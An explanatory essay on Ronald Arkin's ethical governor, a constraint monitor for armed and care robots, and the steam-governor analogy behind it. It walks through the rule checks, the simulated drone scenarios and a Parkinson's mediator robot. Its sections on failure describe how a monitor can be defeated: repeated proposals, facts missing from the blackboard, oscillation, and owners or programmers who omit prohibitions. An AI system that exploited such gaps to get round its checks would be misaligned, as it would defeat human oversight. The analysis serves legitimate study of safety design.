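# Governors and constraint monitors for autonomous robots: how they work and how they fail

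## What a governor and a constraint monitor are

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, chooses what to do and acts without a person directing each movement. Some autonomous robots have an extra layer of software that checks each action before the robot performs it and blocks or changes any action that breaks a rule. The best-known such layer is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed in the late 2000s for armed military robots. Arkin named it after the governor of the steam engine and paired it with an "ethical adaptor", which restricts the robot after one of its actions has caused more harm than predicted.

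### Where the layer sits

Most autonomous robots have sensors, a controller and actuators. One example is a delivery robot, a knee-high wheeled box that carries groceries along a pavement. Its sensors are cameras and laser rangefinders, which measure the distance to kerbs, walls and people. The controller is the part of its software that proposes what to do next. Many times a second, it turns the measurements into a new command, such as "go forward at 1.5 metres per second". The actuators are the motors and brakes that turn the command into movement.

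In the simplest robots, the controller sends commands straight to the motors. An intervention layer is any component between the controller and the actuators that can block, change or replace a proposed action. Suppose a woman steps out of a doorway two metres ahead of the delivery robot, and the controller keeps proposing 1.5 metres per second because its programmers gave too much weight to punctual delivery. The intervention layer has a rule that the robot may not exceed 0.5 metres per second within three metres of a person. The rule applies here, so the layer sends the motors a command for 0.5 metres per second, while the controller's proposal stays at 1.5.

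A constraint monitor is an intervention layer that compares the robot's state and proposed action with explicit rules or limits while the robot runs. Some other intervention layers have no rules, such as an emergency-stop button, which cuts power to the motors whatever the robot is doing. Engineers also test robots against rules before release, but those tests cannot stop a robot in operation. The monitor applies its rules to statements about the situation, such as "there is a person within three metres". These statements, called the monitor's evidence, come from the sensors and sometimes from outside sources such as a map.

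An ethical governor is one kind of constraint monitor. The name refers to Arkin's design, whose rules come from the laws of war and from military orders, and to later designs modelled on it. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it as a "bolt-on component" between the robot's existing control software and its actuators. In their design, that software has a slower part that plans missions and routes and a faster part that reacts to the robot's immediate surroundings. When the governor intervenes, it notifies the planning part so the robot can look for another way to carry out its mission, and warns the human operator that the robot was about to break a rule.

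### Four devices from the age of steam

The governor was one of several ways steam engineers kept a machine within bounds. Four of their devices differ in when they act and what they do to the machine.

The centrifugal governor holds an engine near a chosen speed. James Watt began fitting it to his engines in 1788, borrowing a mechanism that millwrights already used. Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms from a vertical spindle, which the engine turns. If the engine speeds up, say because a worker has disconnected one of the machines it drives, the balls swing outward and rise. Their arms move a collar on the spindle, and a linkage from the collar partly closes the valve in the steam pipe. Less steam reaches the engine and it slows. If it slows too far, the balls sink and the valve opens again. The governor makes small adjustments to the steam flow, up and down, for as long as the engine runs.

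A safety valve on a boiler stays closed most of the time. A spring or weight holds a disc over an opening until the steam pushes up harder than the force holding the disc down. The valve opens at a pressure equal to that force divided by the disc's area, so 500 newtons on a disc of 10 square centimetres sets it to open at 500,000 pascals, or about five atmospheres, above the outside air pressure. Steam then escapes until the pressure has dropped, and the disc closes and can lift again.

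An interlock permits an action only if some condition holds. In the signal boxes of steam railways, metal bars connected the lever for each signal to the levers for the points, the movable rails that send a train one way or the other. If the points were set the wrong way, the bars locked the signal lever, so the signalman could not signal a train to proceed. Setting the points correctly released the lever. The interlock did not affect how fast the train then went.

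A fusible plug is a brass plug with a core of soft metal, such as lead or tin, that screws into the top plate of a steam engine's firebox. Water normally covers the plate and keeps the plug cool. If the water falls too low, the core melts and steam blows through the hole into the fire, which alerts the crew and helps to damp the flames. The plug works only once, so the engine cannot run again until someone fits a new one.

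Arkin and colleagues chose the name because Watt's governor was meant to keep the engine running safely and "within predefined bounds of performance". In the robot, they write, the bounds are ethical. They compare the purposes of the two devices and do not claim that the robot's governor works by the same mechanism.

### Arkin's hypothesis

According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Arkin submitted a three-part proposal for the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years. His final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), describes two aims. One was to find out what soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public thought about robots that kill. The other was to build an artificial "conscience", meaning software that limits a robot's actions according to the laws of war and other military rules.

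The research hypothesis behind Arkin's engineering was that intelligent robots "can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can", as he told the *New York Times* in 2008 (the publisher of his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* reprints the remark). He has never promised a perfect robot, but he argues that one that breaks the laws of war less often than soldiers do would save civilian lives.

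In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin gives six reasons for expecting this. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure who it is facing. Engineers can give it sensors that work better than a soldier's eyes. It can operate without the fear and anger that lead soldiers to commit crimes. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which Arkin thinks contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It can combine information from more sources faster than a soldier can. A robot working alongside soldiers could also record and report violations by anyone on the battlefield, and its presence alone might discourage them.

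He bases the human side of the comparison on a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10% of them reported mistreating noncombatants, defined as needlessly hitting or kicking one or damaging Iraqi property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

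These figures are grim, and the true ones may well be worse, since they rest on what troops admitted about themselves. They show that soldiers' conduct could improve, but they don't measure how a robot would do in the same streets. The case for the robot rests on forecasts about sensors and software, as Arkin acknowledges. He lists reliably telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain, and he writes that it is too early to know whether the venture will succeed.

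In the opinion survey Arkin reports, 66% of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier, and 59% thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. More than half (56%) found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in open warfare or covert operations. The percentages are a poor guide to public opinion because the typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who already liked robots. Such a group is probably more welcoming of these machines than most people are.

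### The rules it works from

The laws of war are the treaties and customs, including the Geneva Conventions, that limit what armed forces may do in war. They forbid attacks on civilians, hospitals and cultural monuments, for example. Rules of engagement are a military's instructions to its forces on when, where and against whom they may or must use force in a particular operation. These rules can be stricter than the laws of war but cannot permit what those laws forbid.

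Arkin's design divides the robot's rules into prohibitions, which forbid an action, and obligations, which require one. The laws of war supply only prohibitions, while the rules of engagement supply both. A prohibition might forbid the robot to fire at a target close to a religious building, and an obligation might require it to engage vehicles of a certain class inside a marked area.

Military necessity, in its ordinary legal sense, means that an armed force may use only the force it needs to achieve a legitimate military purpose. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) use the term more narrowly. They hold that a robot should kill only when the law allows it and the mission obliges it to. A robot that finds an enemy soldier it could lawfully shoot therefore does not shoot unless its orders for that mission specifically call for the attack.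 They chose this stricter test partly because it helps establish who is responsible, since somebody must write down the obligation and somebody must accept it before the robot leaves the base.

Proportionality requires that the harm an attacker expects to cause to civilians and their property not be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker hopes to gain. Firing a missile at a radio mast in an empty field meets this requirement, but firing it at the same mast beside a block of flats could easily violate it, since the advantage is no greater and many more deaths are expected. The related principle of double effect, an older idea from just war theory, excuses the death of innocent people if the attacker foresaw it but did not intend it. Arkin adopts a more demanding version from the philosopher Michael Walzer, the principle of double intention, which also requires the attacker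 to make a deliberate effort to keep civilian casualties down.

These terms are military, but the architecture does not have to be. Zyga (2012) notes in *How to make ethical robots* that civilian robots would have their own limits, suited to their purposes, and Arkin told the robotics website Robohub that he believed the same framework could work for personal care robots. His laboratory later adapted the governor to monitor interactions between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers.

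### The four parts of the architecture

The ethical governor is one of four parts in Arkin's design. It checks each lethal action that the controller proposes and permits only those that an obligation requires and no prohibition forbids. Ethical behavioural control builds the limits into the controller itself, so that it proposes fewer forbidden actions. When an action causes more harm than predicted, the ethical adaptor raises a program variable that Arkin calls guilt, which restricts what the robot may do later. Before a mission, the responsibility advisor shows operators and commanders what they will be answerable for if they send the robot out, and requires them to accept that responsibility.

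The advisor is the only part that mainly deals with people. In Arkin and colleagues' design, the operator reads every obligation that authorises lethal force on the coming mission, along with its justification, and ticks them off one at a time. The operator must also confirm that they have been trained on the prohibitions. The advisor is also involved when a human decides to override the monitor, either by disabling it or by permitting an action it has blocked. Only a person may set the robot's rules aside. That person is first warned about the consequences and then accepts responsibility for what follows.

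By the end of the grant, Arkin's group had working prototypes of the governor, the advisor and the adaptor in MissionLab, the laboratory's software for specifying and simulating robot missions. The group tested the governor in scenarios involving a simulated fixed-wing drone. Arkin's final report lists no separate prototype of ethical behavioural control.

### Before and after the action

The governor acts after the controller has produced a command and before the actuators receive it. Arkin's report to the Army describes this work as "post facto suppression of unethical behavior", where "post facto" means after the controller's proposal, not after any damage. In that interval, the governor can do two different things.

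A monitor can prevent a forbidden action or replace it with one that the rules allow. Arkin and colleagues describe prevention as turning the forbidden action into the null response, a "do nothing" output, so the drone does not release its weapon and carries on with its mission. A replacement might be a strike with a smaller weapon. For the delivery robot, a monitor can prevent the action by withholding the command to drive forward, or replace it by sending the motors a speed of 0.5 metres per second instead of 1.5. The fallback is whatever takes over when a monitor intervenes, whether a single substitute action or a simpler controller that brings the robot to a halt.

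An adaptor responds after an action, once harm has happened and the robot or a person has noticed it. Suppose the delivery robot's sensors miss a man's foot and a wheel runs over it. A monitor can no longer block that action, but an adaptor can lower the robot's top speed for the rest of the day, or keep it off crowded pavements until an engineer has examined it. This protects the people the robot meets next but does not help the injured man. Repair, which means making good a wrong already done to someone, is a separate task.

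## How an ethical governor decides

In 2009, Arkin built a working prototype of the ethical governor with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan from his laboratory. It supervises a simulated drone armed with missiles and bombs. Half of the software turns data about the situation into evidence, and the other half applies the rules to it. The last component before the actuators, the lethality permitter, lets an attack through only if the rules allow it.

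### From a proposed attack to a list of facts

The governor starts when the controller proposes an attack. Suppose the drone's camera has detected a column of enemy vehicles and the controller proposes to bomb it. A component called the evidence generator receives the proposal, the sensor data, information about the target, the boundaries of the mission area and any intelligence the drone has received from elsewhere.

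The evidence generator turns all this into short true-or-false statements. One of them, "TargetDiscriminated", means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Others might be that the target is near a hospital, or that it lies inside a kill zone, an area where the drone's orders allow it to attack.

Sensor readings are rarely certain, so the statement about identification needs a cut-off. In Arkin's design, the perception software gives each object a class, such as "combatant", and a certainty score, which must reach the mission's threshold. If the threshold were 0.9 and the software classed an object as a tank with 0.85 certainty, the governor would treat the object as unidentified. The drone could then fly round for a better look.

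The generator writes its statements to the evidence blackboard, an area of memory that the other half of the governor reads. It recomputes them each time the controller sends a proposal, because a truck that was outside the kill zone a minute ago may be inside it now.

### What a rule looks like

Each rule is a small record, which the designers call a constraint. This is the record for the prohibition on attacking targets near cultural landmarks:

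| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | The legal text that protects cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art and science |
| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The logical form gives the conditions under which the rule applies. The type determines whether the rule then forbids the attack or requires it, and the activity field switches the rule on or off for the mission. The operator can use the origin and the two descriptions to find out which law or order a decision was based on, but these fields do not affect the decision.

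Because the logical form joins two statements with "and", the prohibition applies only if both are true. On its own, this formula would not stop the drone from firing at an unidentified figure outside a museum, since "TargetDiscriminated" would be false. The governor covers that case with a separate identification check, which it runs before it evaluates any prohibition.

The governor keeps its rules in two databases. Long-term memory holds those from the laws of war, which rarely change, and the design requires "two-key permission" to alter them. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. The constraint marshaller collects the active rules from both databases and passes them to the constraint interpreter, a logic program written in Lisp. The interpreter checks each statement in a rule's logical formula against the blackboard, then works out whether the whole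 formula is true.

This is simple logic, and Arkin and colleagues thought it was enough because the laws of war and the rules of engagement are fairly clear about what they forbid or require. For healthcare and other close interactions between people and robots, they expected to need deontic logic, which has special symbols for what an agent must, may and must not do. Explicit rules of either kind also make a decision easier to explain. Arkin told Weng (2017) in *Technical challenges in machine ethics* that a neural network may give good results, but people can't get an explanation from it afterwards.

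### The order of the checks

The interpreter evaluates an attack only if the drone has authority to use lethal force, the attack serves some military need, and a person has accepted responsibility for it. It then runs the checks in a fixed order.

1. The robot must have identified the target with sufficient certainty.
2. Every active prohibition must evaluate to false.
3. At least one active obligation must evaluate to true.
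4. A search must find a way of carrying out the attack that does not cause too much collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property.

In symbols, the governor permits the attack only if

D ∧ ¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₘ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ P

is true. D stands for successful identification, each F for a prohibition, each O for an obligation and P for a successful search. The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

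Under the formula, a single prohibition blocks an attack, however many obligations call for it. The drone also holds its fire if nobody has written an obligation that fits the target. But a prohibition applies only if the blackboard contains the facts that trigger it, so the rule that protects cemeteries has no effect if a nearby cemetery isn't recorded there.

After a refusal, the next step depends on which check failed. If no obligation holds, the drone continues its mission. If a prohibition applies, the interpreter sends a suppression message to the lethality permitter, which removes the weapon release from the command. The planning software and the operator receive the name of the rule. The algorithm also covers enemies who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. The robot reclassifies them as noncombatants and notifies friendly forces to take them prisoner.

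The 2009 version of the main algorithm goes straight from the proportionality search to "Engage Target", with no branch for a failed search. Arkin and colleagues added that branch in their 2012 version, so the robot does not engage if it cannot achieve proportionality.

### The search for a proportionate attack

A component called the collateral damage estimator carries out the search. It has a table of figures for each weapon, which the designers made up for the demonstration. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles, the figures are:

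| Weapon | Chance of destroying the target | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to noncombatants | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The estimator begins with the most effective weapon. It goes through the positions from which the drone could release that weapon and destroy the target, and discards any that would break a prohibition, for example because the blast would reach a hospital. For each remaining position it estimates the damage to buildings and the casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly forces. The result is a value called "carnage", and the estimator keeps the position with the lowest one.

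It then has to determine whether that much damage is acceptable. This depends on the target's military necessity, here a number from 1 to 5 that expresses how important it is to destroy the target. Arkin told Weng that a human being assigns it. The estimator looks up the number in this table:

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage the governor accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
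| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

If the damage is acceptable, the search stops and the drone attacks with that weapon from that position. If the damage is too high, or if every position would break a prohibition, the estimator moves to the next most effective weapon and repeats the search. If no weapon qualifies, the governor blocks the attack.

The designers also invented the entries in this second table. Levels 3 and 4 are identical, and level 5 allows any amount of collateral damage, provided the attack breaks no prohibition. A table like this probably can't capture the legal idea of proportionality, but it lets anyone see how much harm to civilians the drone may cause for a target of a given importance, and argue that the entry is wrong.

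The search order also matters because the estimator starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first acceptable result. It therefore finds the least harmful way to use that weapon, rather than the least harmful attack overall. If using the larger weapon stays under the limit, the estimator won't select a smaller one, even if the smaller one would hurt nobody.

### The funeral and the convoy

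The designers ran the governor in the MissionLab simulator. In both scenarios described here, the drone flies a set route with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. It may attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. The area contains no known high-priority targets, so the military necessity is 2. The controller proposes an attack on every enemy it identifies, so all the restraint has to come from the governor. The designers chose this controller for the demonstration and expected a real robot's controller to have its own ethical limits.

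In the first scenario, which Arkin and colleagues based loosely on a real event, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The controller proposes an attack, and the evidence generator writes four relevant statements to the blackboard: the target is within the kill zone, the robot has identified it, it is a group of soldiers, and it is near a cultural landmark. The interpreter fetches the active rules and checks the prohibitions first. Both halves of the cultural-landmark formula are true, so the prohibition applies, and the lethality permitter suppresses the attack without the governor checking the obligations or running the proportionality search.

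The legal text in the rule mentions historic monuments and buildings dedicated to religion, art, science and charity, but not cemeteries. The governor protected this one because the designers had counted it as a cultural landmark. People had done all but the last and easiest part of the legal reasoning before the drone took off, and the interpreter did that part.

In the second scenario, the drone finds a convoy in the other kill zone. A hospital is a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building is to the north, and a taxi has stopped to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and an obligation requires the drone to engage enemy convoys. The attack therefore passes the first three checks, and the search begins with the GBU-12.

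Some release positions would put the hospital inside the 500-foot radius of damage to buildings. The estimator discards them because the laws of war forbid attacks on hospitals. It also rejects positions that would damage the apartment building, because that would be too much collateral damage at this level of military necessity. At level 5, the governor could accept the apartment building's destruction if no better position existed, but it would protect the hospital whatever level a commander gave the target.

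The search then finds a position for the bomb that spares both buildings. But no position reduces the expected civilian casualties to zero, and the one the governor selects could kill the people in the taxi. The governor permits the attack because level 2 allows low collateral damage.

If someone had rated the convoy 1 instead of 2, the bomb would have failed the test and the estimator would have gone on to the Hellfire. On the designers' figures, that missile harms civilians within 20 feet instead of 2,000, so it might have spared the taxi, but it has only a 20% chance of destroying the convoy. The lives of the people in the taxi depended on one digit that a person had typed in before the mission. Perhaps any armed force has to make such choices, but they are easy to overlook when the output is only "permissible".

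The scenarios show that the software applies its rules as written. It stops at the first prohibition that applies, searches for a release position if none applies, and reports its reasons. This is useful to confirm, because a rule that looks sound on paper can still fail in code. But the scenarios don't test whether a drone could find the facts for itself, such as whether the people in the cemetery are soldiers or mourners. As Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, the governor is given the information it needs up front.

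Arkin and colleagues assume that a robot can tell targets apart accurately and estimate how certain each judgment is, though they wrote in 2012 that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations. Arkin later told Weng that the prototype was a proof of concept that his group never meant for the field. He also said that such systems should be used only in narrow situations, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper, and that his group never tried to encode all the laws of war. Testing his larger hypothesis, that robots could obey those laws better than soldiers do, requires comparing robots' error rate with soldiers', and scripted scenarios with invented weapons data can't provide the robots' rate.

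### A governor for patients and caregivers

Arkin's laboratory later adapted the design from battlefield use to therapy. Parkinson's disease can weaken a patient's control over the facial muscles, leaving the face blank whatever the person feels. Clinicians call this facial masking or an expressive mask. *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Pettinati and Arkin, 2018) reports that even experienced caregivers misjudge patients with the mask as more depressed, less outgoing and less mentally able than patients without it.

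Shim and Arkin, in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, designed a governor for a robot that sits with the patient and the caregiver and steps in when the dignity of either is at risk. The governor keeps the evidence generator and the blackboard, but it has no attack or other proposed action to check. Its prohibitions and obligations now apply to the people. The robot stays out of the conversation until one of them breaks a rule, and then the governor itself produces something for the robot to say or do.

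This change required a different kind of rule. The military governor only decides whether the drone may fire, so its rules need only be true or false. The new governor has to choose among several responses, so Shim and Arkin gave each of its six rules an "if" part, which states the conditions, and a "then" part, which points to a set of responses.

| Rule | What triggers it | Something the robot might say |
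|---|---|---|
| No yelling | The patient's voice stays well above its usual volume for too long | "Let's calm down now." |
| No foul language | The patient uses too many foul words | "Let's calm down now." |
| No interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver, apart from sounds such as "uh-huh" | "Let's calm down now." |
| No withdrawing | The patient's voice stays below a certain volume for too long | "Could you please answer those questions?" |
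| Stay in the session | A pressure sensor finds the patient's seat empty for too long | "Could you come back and continue the session?" |
| Keep everyone safe | The situation matches a known risk to the patient or the caregiver | "I think it's not safe. Let's stop it now." |

The triggers rely on things a machine can measure. The robot sets the threshold for yelling by adding a margin to the patient's average volume during the first few minutes of the session. The time limit on the seat sensor prevents a false alarm when a patient shifts position. For the safety rule, the governor compares the situation with a list of risks drawn from the patient's medical history and the doctor's instructions. Shim and Arkin left the exact thresholds for volume and time to later experiments.

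Several rules can apply at once, as when a patient swears while doing something the doctor has listed as dangerous. The governor then ranks the responses in an order an expert has set in advance, with safety at the top. The robot speaks only one line, from the highest-ranked set, so here it would ask the two people to stop. It can add gestures from the lower-ranked set if they do not need the same motors. The governor also keeps a short history of the session, and the robot does not repeat a response that has failed to stop a violation.

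The rules came from clinical literature, not all of it about Parkinson's disease. The three rules about anger draw partly on a manual for outpatient substance abuse treatment, which advises staff to tell angry patients which behaviour is not allowed and what will follow if it continues. An occupational therapist who specialised in Parkinson's disease then reviewed the rules. The therapist wanted safety to come first, asked for more use of each patient's medical history and warned that the robot's responses must not blame patients. Shim and Arkin revised the governor accordingly.

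Even after the revision, five of the six rules apply only to the patient's behavior. A caregiver who shouts, swears or talks over the patient breaks none of them. This is strange for a project that began with caregivers misreading patients. The withdrawal rule has another problem. Parkinson's disease often weakens the voice, so the robot could ask a patient who is speaking softly why they are so quiet.

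### Testing the robot mediator

By 2017 Shim, Arkin and Michael Pettinati had put the governor on a humanoid robot. Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, describes how they evaluated it. They simulated several situations in which the robot had to intervene and showed videos of them to people aged 60 or older. They then interviewed the viewers about the robot's actions and whether its responses were appropriate, and used the answers to look for ways to improve the governor's rules and behaviour.

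This was a reasonable first step, since it spared real patients from a clumsy robot. But an older person watching a video can judge only whether an intervention looks polite and well timed, not how it feels to have a robot tell you to calm down in front of your caregiver or whether the caregiver treats you better afterwards. In February 2017, Arkin told Weng that the group had not yet tested the governor with Parkinson's patients and hoped to do so in the final year of its grant.

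Pettinati and Arkin's 2018 design also considers the caregiver's behaviour. Their model describes the state of the relationship instead of listing offences by the patient. Problem states include a caregiver who looks away or raises their voice, and a patient who withdraws or becomes aggressive. The model also covers a person whose words and expression do not match, or who fails to respond to what the other is feeling. The robot tries to encourage empathy if the caregiver is inattentive, and to lift the patient's mood if they are low. When it detects several problems, it responds to the most important one.

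When Pettinati and Arkin published this model, they were still setting up a study of it. In the first stage, human coders would label the states in recorded interactions, and the software would have to detect the same ones. In the second, the robot would detect the states and intervene without human help.

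## Whether the steam-engine analogy holds

Naming the ethical governor after Watt's device suggests that it will work, since engineers have controlled engines with governors for more than two centuries. Written out as an argument, the comparison runs like this:

1. A governor keeps a powerful machine, the steam engine, within bounds that engineers have set.
2. A robot's controller is a kind of engine, one that produces behaviour.
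3. For an armed robot, the bounds that matter are ethical.
4. A governor can therefore keep the robot within ethical bounds.

Governors do control steam engines, and a robot's controller resembles an engine in that both keep producing output until something restrains them. But this similarity doesn't show that a governor can keep a robot within ethical limits, just as a thermostat's control of a room's temperature doesn't show that a similar device could control an argument between the people in it. The analogy holds only if ethical limits resemble engine speed in the ways that make a governor effective. The device must be able to measure how far the machine has strayed, its correction must bring the machine back, and the people who run the machine must want the device to work.

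Arkin and colleagues compare only the purposes of the two devices, so their design could be sound even if the analogy fails. Still, a reassuring name affects what the public and the army expect of a weapon. The most direct attack on the analogy comes from Andreas Matthias, a philosopher who spent more than a decade as a software developer. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), he calls the metaphor "dangerously misleading".

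### Adjusting and blocking

Watt's governor responds only to the engine's speed, and its correction grows as the speed moves further from the target. This is negative feedback, in which a device measures a machine's output and uses the measurement to push the output back towards a target.

The governor does not hold that value exactly. Farm Collector, a magazine about old farm machinery, explains that an engine under a heavier load settles at a lower speed, because the governor opens the steam valve wider only if the speed has dropped. An engine set to 100 revolutions a minute might run steadily at 97 with a threshing machine attached. This difference, called the offset, is acceptable on a farm. An offset in a rule against bombing hospitals would be intolerable, because the robot would follow the rule less strictly as the pressure to complete its mission increased.

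Arkin's prototype has no such offset because, for most decisions, it either permits the attack or blocks it. This makes it closer to the interlock in a railway signal box, which either frees the signal lever or holds it.

The search for a proportionate attack is the part that most resembles adjustment, since it can change the weapon and where the drone releases it. But the governor makes that choice before the attack, using predicted damage. After the drone releases the bomb, the governor can't measure the result and correct it, whereas Watt's device does so many times a minute.

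This helps Arkin in one respect, because interlocks have a good record on railways and a simple yes-or-no rule is easier to check than a device that is always adjusting. The drawback is that a wrongly permitted attack is final, whereas an engine governor that leaves the valve too far open for one second can correct the mistake in the next. Arkin's governor also evaluates an attack afresh each time the controller proposes it, so repeated proposals create more chances for a wrong permission.

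Suppose each check has a 1% chance of wrongly passing a forbidden attack, and the controller proposes the same attack 100 times while the drone circles. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one proposal gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The true figure would probably be lower, because the checks would rely on the same camera's view of the same scene, so their errors would not be independent. Even so, each repeated proposal adds to the risk of a forbidden attack, whereas repetition makes the steam engine safer.

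### Maxwell's unstable governors

Real engine governors can also malfunction. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell studied the problem in "On Governors", which the Royal Society published in 1868. According to the Clerk Maxwell Foundation, he took it up after Fleeming Jenkin, a colleague on an electrical standards committee, had worked on improving governor designs.

The problem was that the engine's speed oscillated. A governor's moving parts have inertia, so it reacts slightly late. When the engine speeds up, the governor begins to close the valve, but it is still closing it after the engine has slowed to the right speed. The engine then runs too slowly, the governor opens the valve too far, and the cycle repeats.

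Maxwell showed that a small disturbance to the engine's speed can do four things. It can grow steadily, fade steadily, swing back and forth with growing swings, or swing back and forth with shrinking ones. A good governor allows only the two that die away. For Jenkin's governor, which slowed the machine with a brake, the condition for this is

G < Y (F/M + Y/B)

G is how strongly the brake acts for a given movement of the governor. Y is the fluid friction that resists the governor's movement, and F is the force with which excess speed drives it. M and B are the inertia of the machine and the governor. If every quantity except G equals 1, the right-hand side is 2. A disturbance then fades if G is 1, but if G is 3, the swings grow until the governor hits the ends of its travel, which Maxwell called a "dancing motion". His remedy was to add friction, for example with a weight moving in a thick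 liquid.

So a stronger governor is not always safer. A monitor that intervenes repeatedly can oscillate, unlike a single decision to block an attack. Suppose the delivery robot that must slow to 0.5 metres per second within three metres of a person is behind a woman walking the same way at 1 metre per second. At its normal 1.5 metres per second, the robot catches up with her, comes within three metres and slows down. She then moves more than three metres ahead, and the robot speeds up again. It could repeat this for the whole street without ever breaking its rule. Engineers can prevent this by making the robot wait until she is, say, four metres away before it speeds up.

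Arkin's design also has a loop of this sort. When the governor blocks an attack, the planning software makes a new plan, and the controller may then propose another action that the governor blocks. The funeral and convoy scenarios each stop after one decision, so they don't test how the governor and the planner behave together over a long mission.

### Whether ethics is a matter of correcting errors

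Matthias objects to modelling ethical control as feedback at all. In his view, the governor concept treats it as correcting deviations from a "reference ethical action", and moral behaviour does not work that way.

An engine running at 103 revolutions a minute instead of 100 has an error of 3, which the governor can shrink by closing the valve. Choices can't always be corrected this way. If the delivery robot is heading straight towards someone standing on the pavement, it can safely pass on the left or the right, but a device that took the average of those two paths as its reference would steer it into the person. Other moral choices, such as whether a soldier should obey an order to shoot a prisoner, have no scale on which to make a small correction.

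This is a good objection to the metaphor but a weaker one to the prototype. An interlock checks whether an attack fits any description on a list of forbidden things, rather than calculating how far the attack is from an ideal one. Someone can reject the comparison with Watt's device and still think such a list is useful.

The objection does apply to some parts of Arkin's work. The collateral damage estimator's "carnage" value puts dead civilians and damaged buildings on a single scale. The ethical adaptor, which responds to harm that has already happened, is a true feedback device. Matthias also objects that the concept confuses laws, rules of engagement and moral rules, but this concerns the choice of rules more than the mechanism.

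### Conscience and dissent

Matthias also argues that the governor model overlooks "the central role of conscience and dissent in morality". People sometimes do the right thing by refusing what others expect. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a medical reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in other countries, although the company applying to sell it kept pressing her. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. A governor that used the expectations around her as its reference value would have treated her refusal as an error.

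A defender of the feedback model could answer that conscience is a second feedback loop, inside the person, that compares her conduct with her own standards. That might describe Kelsey, but she had also worked out for herself what her standards required of a new drug with little supporting evidence, and a governor has no part that does this.

In *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, a German-language interview (Reisener and Lehr, 2012), Matthias noted that some people in Nazi Germany saved lives by refusing orders, and that some soldiers refused to shoot their fellow citizens during the Arab Spring. He asked what would have happened if those governments had owned armed robots that carried out every order.

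A robot with Arkin's governor would refuse some orders. Arkin and colleagues asked whether a lethal robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, and answered "an unequivocal yes". A drone told to bomb the funeral would refuse. But the robot can refuse an order only if it conflicts with a rule in its memory. It can't decide that a rule is wrong, or that an attack is monstrous for a reason nobody wrote down. A dictator's programmers could leave out the inconvenient prohibitions and add an obligation to fire on crowds in the main square, and the governor would then reliably enforce the dictator's wishes.

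Human independence also has a drawback, which is that soldiers break good rules as well as bad ones. About a tenth of the troops in the Surgeon General's survey reported mistreating noncombatants. When Reisener and Lehr raised the findings of the army's mental health teams, Matthias answered that every shop has some shoplifters, yet nobody concludes that only machines should go shopping. The reply is funny but weak, because the stakes in a shop are much lower.

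An estimate of how often soldiers refuse criminal orders, compared with how often they commit crimes that their orders forbid, would settle the matter. Neither Matthias nor Arkin provides one. The answer probably differs between armies. An army that teaches the laws of war and punishes violations has less to lose by giving up soldiers' ability to refuse orders than one whose commanders order massacres.

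A post on OxPol, the University of Oxford's politics blog, makes a related objection. A drone pilot judges the situation and then acts, so the consequences result from his decision. The post argues that a genuinely autonomous governor replaces that judgement with an algorithm's result, which separates human judgement from the act. In Arkin's design, people still exercise some judgement, but they do so before the mission and for whole types of target, so nobody decides whether hitting a particular convoy is worth killing the people in a particular taxi.

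### Who gains when the device fails

The owner of a steam-powered cotton mill wanted a steady engine because thread breaks when the machinery runs too fast. The governor kept the engine steady, so the owner had no reason to tamper with it. An officer in charge of an armed robot, however, may badly want the attack that the governor has just blocked. Matthias argues that this clash of interests did not exist with the original governor, that Arkin's proposal overlooks it, and that it makes effective control of the robot impossible in the form Arkin proposed.

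Matthias was blunter in his interview with Reisener and Lehr. He said that an impartial morality would sometimes favour the enemy, and that an army can't accept this, so it will build in an interpretation that favours its own side. Military officials write the rules of engagement behind closed doors, and the program that applies them is secret, even from the enemy, who has an interest in how it treats him. Matthias concluded that the military has no interest in seeing the moral software really work.

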